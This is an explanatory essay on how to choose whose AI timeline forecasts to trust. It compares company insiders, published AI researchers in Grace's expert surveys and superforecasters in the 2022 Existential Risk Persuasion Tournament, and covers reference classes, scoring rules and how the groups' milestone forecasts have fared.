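# Choosing a reference class for AI timeline forecasts: company insiders, AI experts and superforecasters compared

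## Reference classes, forecaster groups and how forecasts are scored

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone, ideally with a probability for each possible date. The most discussed milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. There are no earlier AGIs to base an estimate on, so most people who need a date start from someone else's forecast. AI researchers, company executives and practised forecasters have given dates that are decades apart.

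*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the heads of leading AI companies were predicting human-level or superhuman AI for 2026 to 2029, while the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) put AGI at 2050. The two groups were forecasting fairly similar systems. In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. The 2050 forecast is for a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. It is debatable which standard is higher, since Nobel-level work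 is harder but the 2050 definition is broader. Even so, the difference in wording seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty years. Anyone planning around one of these dates must decide whose forecast to start from, which means choosing a reference class.

### The reference class problem

A reference class is the set of cases one treats as comparable to the case at hand. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn saw that any single case belongs to many such sets. His example was John Smith, a consumptive Englishman who is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living there, and that nine in ten consumptives benefit. Smith's chance of benefiting is then 10% if he is classed as an Englishman and 90% if he is classed as a consumptive, and these statistics alone don't show which class is right.

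In the 1930s, the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works if someone has counted consumptive Englishmen in Madeira, but usually nobody has. Narrowing the class also shrinks the sample, until the class contains only Smith and there are no statistics to use. In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that people who define probability as degree of belief face the same problem, because they must specify which facts about Smith they are conditioning on.

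A reference class for AI forecasts can consist of past events. These might be technologies that a research field deliberately set out to build, used to see how long each took, or inventions that transformed the economy, used to see how often one comes along. The class can also consist of forecasters, which is the sense that matters most here. A class of forecasters has something like a base rate too, namely how well its earlier forecasts turned out. It also has Venn's difficulty, since one person can belong to several classes. A machine-learning scientist at an AI company is both an AI expert and a company insider, and if she did well in a forecasting tournament ten years ago, she is also a superforecaster.

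### Inside and outside views

The best-known argument for consulting a reference class comes from a failed textbook project. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish the draft. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

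Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's specialist in curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of one that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox rated it a little below average. Fox knew this history but had not connected it with his own project, and minutes earlier his estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but nobody ever used it.

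Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky named the two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as how many chapters are written and how many remain, and adds a few months for safety. A forecaster taking the outside view starts from how a class of similar cases turned out. Kahneman treats the base rate as an anchor and expects people to move away from it when they have reason to. For example, someone who knows only that a woman lives in New York would guess the average height of women there, but would guess higher after learning that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team. Kahneman concedes that the near-perfect forecast in his own case "was surely a fluke" and claims only that a properly chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies.

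Fox could think of quite a few teams that had done the same job, but nobody forecasting AGI has such precedents, so people have come to use "outside view" for other methods too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the short-timeline scenario *AI 2027*, complained about this in 2021 and listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. The list included reference class forecasting, but also extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by feel, correcting for a suspected bias, deferring to a survey, and simply distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

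He also objected that the experiments favouring the outside view had tested reference class forecasting, and people were using the term to lend credibility to methods that those experiments had not tested. He asked them to drop both phrases and name the method they were using. Some readers thought this excessive, since speakers usually make clear which method they mean, and preferred to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a stricter test. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, he argued, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view.

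Kokotajlo seems to me to be right about AI timelines in particular, because of one detail in his lists.

 

Deferring to a large group, such as everyone who answered an expert survey, counts there as an outside view, while deferring to a trusted few counts as an inside view. That usage makes someone who adopts the 2050 median seem modest and someone who adopts a company leader's date seem partisan, though both are adopting other people's forecasts. Whether the large group or the small one deserves deference depends on their track records, not on these labels.

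### The groups

Insiders are the leaders and technical staff of the companies that build the most capable models. They see new systems before anyone else, and their employers raise money based on what those systems might become. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, considers both facts when assessing their forecasts. It concludes more generally that there are "only different groups of experts with different weaknesses".

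AI experts are people with research or professional knowledge of AI, but studies define the group differently. The largest surveys contact people who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Murphy and colleagues instead chose 339 people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, policy researchers and key technical staff at frontier AI companies. Their panel can therefore include economists whom the conference surveys would never contact. Some of their experts are also company insiders, which makes the two groups harder to compare.

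The first superforecasters were chosen through a forecasting contest. Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to compete at predicting world events, such as whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen. One of the five, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year, the project put the top 2% together in elite groups, the psychologist Barbara Mellers told Knowledge at Wharton. Most of today's superforecasters qualified that way. The rest earned the title later through high accuracy on a public site, Good Judgment Open.

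*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the forecasters selected as the top 2% stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, two years in a row. This is good evidence of skill, because people who made the top 2% by luck should become less accurate the following year. But teamwork may explain part of the result, since the project also put its best forecasters in teams with one another, and its own experiments showed that teamwork improves accuracy. The selection also didn't test knowledge of AI, and a four-year tournament could not test forecasts of dates decades away.

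Open platforms let anyone sign up and forecast, then combine the answers. Metaculus matters most for AI timelines, and a single question about AGI there has drawn nearly 2,000 forecasts. Participants choose whether to join, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. These studies also survey samples of the public. The expert panel's public sample has about 1,400 Americans, many of them keen participants in earlier research, and the researchers reweight their answers to match the national population.

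### Medians and distributions

"The median forecast is 2050" can mean that one person gives a 50% chance of the event happening by 2050, or that 2050 is the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. Expert panels usually combine the two by reporting the median of their members' 50% dates.

Many of these dates are also conditional. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and, if it does, even odds that it comes by 2050. Her overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% some years later. The panel's 2050 date is conditional in the same way, but headlines tend to omit the condition.

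A full timeline is a curve giving the probability that the milestone has arrived by each date. Surveys sample a few points on it. Murphy and colleagues asked a panel of experts to forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median forecast was 18% and the median 25th percentile was 9%, so the typical expert saw a three-in-four chance that the share would be at least 9%. Forecasters in a group also disagree with one another, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends plotting the band that holds the middle half of the individual curves. A median alone leaves out both this disagreement, which accounted for 51% of the variation across the panel's questions, and individuals' own uncertainty, which accounted for the other 49%.

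### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts can be scored only on resolved questions, meaning those whose outcome is known. The IARPA tournament used the Brier score, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* defines using squared deviations between the probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gave probability p to an event that happened therefore scores (1 − p)². (Some versions add the same term for the event's not happening, which doubles the number.) The logarithmic score for the same forecast is −ln p. Lower scores are better under both rules.

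Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event has probability q and reports p expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 60% would do best by reporting 100%.

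In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits that he had given a breakthrough of this sort a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. The comparison below shows his penalty beside those of four imaginary forecasters who answered the same question.

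| Probability given to an event that happened | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 7% (Todd) | 0.86 | 2.66 |
| 2% | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.81. The maximum is 1, so lowering the forecast to 2% adds only 0.15. The logarithmic penalty has no maximum, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.69, because the difference between two logarithmic penalties depends only on the ratio of the probabilities. The forecaster at 10% thought the event five times as likely as the one at 2% did, so if the two looked equally credible beforehand, the outcome makes the first five times as credible as the second.

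A low probability scores better than a higher one when the event doesn't happen, which partly offsets the larger penalty when it does. Suppose one of ten forecast events happens. A forecaster who gave each event a 10% chance gets a total penalty of 0.90 on the Brier score and 3.25 on the logarithmic score. One who gave each a 2% chance gets 0.96 and 4.09, which is 7% worse on the Brier score and 26% worse on the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score suits AI timelines well because a 2% chance and a 10% chance of AGI within a few years call for quite different preparations, and the Brier score barely separates them. Its drawback is that one careless answer or badly worded question can outweigh a long and otherwise good record.

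Neither rule corrects for deadlines. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' study gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. After the September 2026 result, that forecast gets a Brier score of only 0.16, against Todd's 0.86, yet the timing may have surprised the experts as much as it did him, because their question allowed thirteen more years. Deadlines also skew any tally made before they pass. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve as yes at any time before then, but it can't resolve as no until 2040 is over. The long-range questions that have resolved by December 2026 are therefore the ones on which AI moved fast, and counting only those will favor forecasters who expected fast progress. A fairer test uses questions whose deadlines have passed, whichever way they resolved.

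## Surveys of published AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and late 2024. The questions have hardly changed, so the series shows how researchers' expectations moved as AI improved. Its best-known result is the combined forecast from 2023 of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047.

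*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) sets a high standard for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), requiring that unaided machines be able to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents exclude tasks where being human is inherently an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They assume that science continues without major disruption and estimate when HLMI will become feasible, even if nobody has adopted it by then.

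### Who answers

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two machine-learning conferences. In 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to about 20,000 authors. The first three surveys had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

The response rate was 15% in 2023 and somewhat higher in 2016, according to Grace in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. The forecast dates would be skewed if respondents expected AI sooner or later than the people who didn't answer. To limit this, the team paid respondents (typically $50), sent many reminders and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

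The team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and people who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Fuller participation from this group would therefore probably have moved the combined date slightly earlier.

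Critics have focused on the survey's questions about human extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. One concern is that researchers who fear AI are more likely to respond. Grace answers by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or a similar catastrophe was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. This is good evidence that worried respondents did not produce the risk figure. But Grace applies the test there only to the risk answers, and researchers who expect a lot from AI soon might also be more likely to answer questions about its future.

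### From individual answers to one date

Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. Half estimate how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2022 AI Impacts discarded logically impossible answers, such as a lower probability for a longer period.

The researchers then fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each person's three points. They average the curves year by year. The headline date, 2047, is the year in which this average reaches 50%, not the middle respondent's date. Suppose three respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 1%, 10% and 70%. The average is 27%, although two of the three think it very unlikely.

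### How the dates moved

| Edition | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

AI Impacts first published a figure of 2059 for the 2022 edition, and some accounts give that year. Small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved the figure to 2060.

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. The wider list of venues doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since Grace and colleagues found the difference statistically significant among respondents who named years (p = 0.0001). ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. People who had expected such progress would have had little reason to change their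 dates, so the jump suggests that most of the 2022 respondents had not expected it. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027.

The 2024 edition had 1,580 respondents, and AI Impacts published the results in 2026. Expected timelines seem to have kept getting shorter, since the full title of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* ends with "sooner than we thought".

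### Tasks against occupations

The right-hand column of the table gives dates for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These dates should have been almost the same as those for HLMI. In 2023 the team put the HLMI question to 1,714 randomly chosen respondents and the occupations question to another 774, and the combined dates were 69 years apart.

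Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Respondents should therefore think full automation at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. They gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, but full automation only a 20% chance by 2051, according to figures that Tom Adamczewski calculated for AI Impacts in December 2024.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they suggest several. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. Those asked about occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about real jobs may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations"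 but not "tasks", or they may have mistakenly predicted when employers would adopt the machines.

The later date may be the more considered one if thinking about particular jobs pushed it back, but if respondents were predicting adoption, 2116 is a forecast of something the survey didn't ask about. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

For a third estimate, the team asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, and projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years. The team had got 24 years by asking directly about all tasks, and 93 years by asking about all occupations.

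Press reports and papers usually repeat only the HLMI date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Grace had already described the headline date as "biasedly" leaving out the question about labor in *2022 ai expert survey results* (2022).

### Asking for a year or for a probability

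Answers also depend on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, the combined answers of respondents who named the year for a given probability implied a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040, compared with 2057 for those who gave probabilities for set years. The team assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the gap. Asking for probabilities also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

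Adamczewski illustrates the effect with the example of retail sales. Respondents asked for the chance that machines could do the job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Among those asked for the year when that chance would reach 50%, 2043 was at the 85th percentile of answers, so most people named an earlier year.

Nobody knows which wording draws out the more accurate belief, so the survey team weights the two equally. The 2047 date combines two sets of answers that differ by 17 years. The drop between 2022 and 2023 was still large enough to show despite this disagreement. Even the slower set of answers in 2023, at 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

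### How much the analyst decides

Adamczewski also reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the results depended on the method of analysis. The main change was to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and weight them equally. Adamczewski also used the median of the individual curves instead of their average.

| Answers used | How the curves were combined | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
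|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The published paper has 2116 for occupations at 50%, where this recalculation has 2110.)

The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2073, mostly because of the pooling. For either question alone, the mean and the median give similar 50% dates but differ much more in the early and late years. A minority of researchers expect HLMI within a few years, which raises the mean early on, and another minority expect it to take centuries, which lowers the mean later. The median is largely unaffected by either group, so it produces a narrower forecast. A government deciding whether to prepare for HLMI by the early 2030s would see a 20% chance in the original analysis and a much lower one in the new version.

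Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that pooling was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was. There are few workable alternatives. Averaging the years doesn't work because a few respondents enter enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

A gamma distribution often can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, and some of the fits were very poor. One person gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with curves that match every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

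The most useful part of the reanalysis may be its measure of disagreement. On the pooled question, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 between 1% and 60%. Researchers don't seem to know how divided they are. When the team asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

### How the milestone forecasts turned out

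The forecasts for HLMI can't be scored yet. As of December 2026, AI does not do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that it would by 2027. The survey also asks about narrower milestones, such as beating people at particular games or writing a school essay, and some of those have been reached.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first edition, gave even odds that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. It gave the same odds for retail work by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and surgery by 2053. Language models could write a decent school essay by 2023, so the essay forecast was a few years too late.

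In 2023 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, counted how many of the 2016 milestones had arrived and found the forecasts about right overall. This is the researchers' best result so far, but it is limited evidence of their accuracy. Early and late errors can cancel out in a total. The count also covers only seven years, so it tests the near-term forecasts but provides almost no evidence about those for the 2040s and 2050s. Scoring also takes a lot of judgement, because the survey counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab wants to. If no leading lab has seriously tried to build a champion Angry Birds player, the scorer has to guess whether one could.

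Researchers surveyed later also gave different dates from those given in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 conference researchers surveyed by another team in 2019, including some who had answered in 2016, expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts shifted later. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later and three earlier. The survey format may explain part of this shift. Respondents say how many years away a task is, so they can't record that it has already happened, and the survey still includes old tasks whether or not AI has mastered them.

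The 2023 respondents expected somewhat slower progress in coding than occurred. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, and at least even odds that it could download and fine-tune a language model without help. Coding agents can do both in 2026. Todd notes that by April 2026, on one measure, the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time were those that would take a skilled person three hours. An error of about two years is modest, and a forecaster should expect half of their even-odds dates to be too late.

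The errors on mathematics were far larger. The 2023 respondents expected only six of the 39 tasks to take more than ten years, and Grace and colleagues list the waiting times. Counting from 2023, AI would be able to:

- replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper in 2035
- install the electrical wiring in a new house in 2040
- research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 2042
- prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2045
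- solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in 2050

The sixth, working out the equations that govern a virtual world, was also due in 2035.

Todd reports that in the 2024 edition, a year later, the median estimate for AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. That may not be strictly comparable with the 2050 figure, which comes from averaged curves, but researchers show no sign of having brought the date forward. This was the last edition before September 2026, when OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, less than two years after the researchers had answered and about 28 years ahead of their median.

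A single early success doesn't refute a median of 2054, which leaves half the probability for earlier years. Judging how surprised each respondent should be would require their full probability distribution. The problem of unexpired deadlines applies here too. But the respondents also got the order wrong, which long deadlines don't explain. They expected AI to wire a house five years before it could prove publishable theorems and ten years before it could solve a famous open problem. AI has now done the mathematics, but robots still aren't wiring houses.

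AI researchers made the same mistake when asked which jobs would be automated last. When Grace and colleagues sorted the answers by type, computer and mathematical occupations were mentioned most often, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. The researchers tended to think that work like their own would be automated last. They seem to have misjudged which kinds of work would be difficult for AI, so their error is hard to describe as a general habit of adding too many years.

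### Does publishing in AI make someone an expert on its pace?

Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers know the technology and have watched it develop, which should help them guess where it is going. But researchers are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may know little about the money, hardware and politics that also affect the pace of progress. Most respondents to the 2023 survey had not been watching for long either, as the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

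O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, reject the exercise more thoroughly. They object that the survey treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future, that asking for probabilities hides how varied and unsure their opinions are, and that the organisation running it focuses on existential risk. In the summer of 2024, they surveyed 4,260 researchers about their attitudes and worries. They also cite a poll of 475 members of an AI association in which 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

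The complaint about hidden uncertainty applies more to the headlines, which tend to reduce the survey to a single predicted year, than to the survey itself. Each respondent gives a spread of probabilities, and the published charts show how widely the answers range. Grace has the stronger argument on sampling. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their questionnaire. They analysed responses from about 4% of the people they invited. In Grace's 2023 survey, 14% of invitees reached the last question.

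Even with good sampling, a survey only shows what researchers think, and they could all be wrong. Grace writes in the *FAQ* that individual predictions vary so much that most of them must be fairly inaccurate, although the combined forecast might still be good. Grace sees "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable" and recommends treating them as rough estimates, which should often lead people to analyze the question more carefully rather than act on the exact numbers.

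Grace offers two reasons for collecting researchers' forecasts anyway. The first is that the survey showed that some people who work in AI are worried about it, which people used to deny. That is a good reason to ask researchers about risk, but it doesn't support their dates. The second reason does bear on timelines. A government is relying on some guess about the future whether or not it regulates AI, and Grace argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whichever official has to decide. This is a reason to prefer the survey to an official's hunch, but people who forecast for a living, or who build the most capable models, might still do better than the researchers.

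## The 2022 tournament between experts and superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It asked superforecasters and experts the same questions about threats to humanity, including AI, and paid both groups to debate their answers. Philip Tetlock, the institute's co-founder and chief scientist, is the psychologist whose earlier research identified superforecasters by their answers to questions about world events. Both groups in the tournament forecast the same outcomes at the same time, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025, so the tournament allows a more direct comparison than separate surveys do.

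### Participants, stages and payments

The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar (2023) counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, but the Forecasting Research Institute reported 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in September 2025. The later count is probably a correction, and none of the results depends on which count is right.

The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or other fields related to catastrophic risk. A biosecurity specialist therefore counted as an expert even on AI questions, but might know no more about AI than a superforecaster did. The institute therefore also reports separate results for "domain experts", meaning experts forecasting in their own field. On AI questions these are the AI specialists, called "AI experts" below.

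The tournament's experts differed from the conference authors whom Grace surveys. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, said he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

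Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, suspects that both groups were unusual. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he recalls three superforecasters who declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks to join.

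The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their answers. Next the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants had to explain their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

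Forecasters can easily be paid for accuracy on a question that resolves in two years, but not on one that resolves in 2100. For long-range questions, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for correctly predicting what other participants will forecast. The idea is that someone who has thought hard about a question should be better at predicting what other careful people will conclude. But the method doesn't reward anyone for being right when everyone else is wrong, which may matter on a subject as unsettled as AGI. To reward persuasion, the institute also paid cash to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates.

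### The AGI forecasts

To avoid arguing over a definition of AGI, the institute asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar gives the median answers.

| Bostrom affirms AGI by | Superforecasters (27–32 people) | All experts (12–15) | AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
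| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |

Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 answers gives a 50% date in the late 2070s for the superforecasters and in the mid-2050s for the AI experts. The conference researchers surveyed the same summer gave 2060 for HLMI, which is probably a higher standard than Bostrom would require. So the superforecasters seem to have been the most conservative of the three groups.

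Only five AI experts answered, so their median is a single person's answer. The 9% for 2030 looks especially unreliable, because it falls to 3% when experts from other fields are included, while the 2050 figure hardly changes. We can be fairly confident that the experts thought AGI by 2050 about twice as likely as the superforecasters did, but the ninefold gap for 2030 could be due to who happened to answer.

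Another question shows how misleading a sample of five can be. The institute asked for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median of five AI experts was 25%, but when 23 AI experts answered the same question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5%. The superforecasters' forecast barely changed, from 2.75% to 3%. The later survey was unpaid and involved no teamwork, which might explain some of the drop among experts, but the larger sample is the obvious explanation.

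The institute also asked when the first "advanced AI" would be publicly known, defining it as a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve coding problems of job-interview difficulty, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. Nine AI experts gave 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100. Today's models would have little trouble with the general questions or the coding, so the Turing test and the game are the remaining hurdles. Scott Alexander already thought in July 2023 that GPT-4 was close to passing the Turing test, so 2060 looks much too late.

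The participants' views on AGI were not very stable either. After the tournament, the institute asked them for the chance of AGI by 2070, now defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The median superforecaster said 13%, lower than the 20.5% for Bostrom's affirmation by 2050, despite the twenty extra years. A stricter definition and a larger sample could explain that difference, but not the inconsistency within the survey itself, where about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least even odds, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. As in the surveys of researchers, changing the wording moved the answers about as much as changing the group.

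### Four months of argument

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other's views. The organisers had expected debate to bring the two sides together.

Forecasts moved most clearly on the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts went from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris not to read much into even this change, because the usual significance tests assume that forecasters are independent, and these had been debating each other.

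The discussion seems to have changed how much participants on each side agreed with one another about AGI dates. By Hadshar's figures, the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% over the tournament, and the spread of their answers about Bostrom by 42%. The AI experts' spreads grew by 35% and 207% respectively, but there were so few experts that one person changing their mind could produce the increase. The superforecasters' convergence is harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence that they were getting closer to the truth. People who read the same arguments from the same teammates tend to agree more, whether or not the arguments are good.

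Both sides made familiar arguments. Participants who expected AGI sooner said that recent progress was impressive, that making models larger might keep working, and that AI had been beating earlier predictions. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years and that AGI might need new breakthroughs. McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent progress as the same kind of hype that had preceded earlier disappointments. He could not get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree.

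Karger and colleagues argue that participants who weighed evidence impartially should have learned something from each other, so the stalemate is better explained by people looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. That is easier on distant questions, where nobody expects to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and that these participants overestimated how worried other people were.

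Participants also had practical complaints. McCluskey thought 59 questions were far too many and would have preferred to focus on a few central disagreements. In comments on the institute's announcement, others described teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, hastily written notes, and waits of more than a week for a reply. One wanted to set up calls instead.

These complaints are plausible, but better conditions didn't help much when the institute later tried them. It brought together 22 people chosen for their opposing views on AI risk, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Karger says they came to understand each other's arguments well but still hardly converged. The tournament itself closed a month before ChatGPT came out. When the institute went back to some of the forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4's release, most of them kept their answers.

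### The scores in 2025

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the first results, which cover 38 of 172 questions. This total is larger than McCluskey's 59, presumably because it counts each deadline separately. Three of the 38 were about how well the best AI models would score by June 2025 on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. A fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems did in July 2025.

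| Outcome | Probability from AI experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

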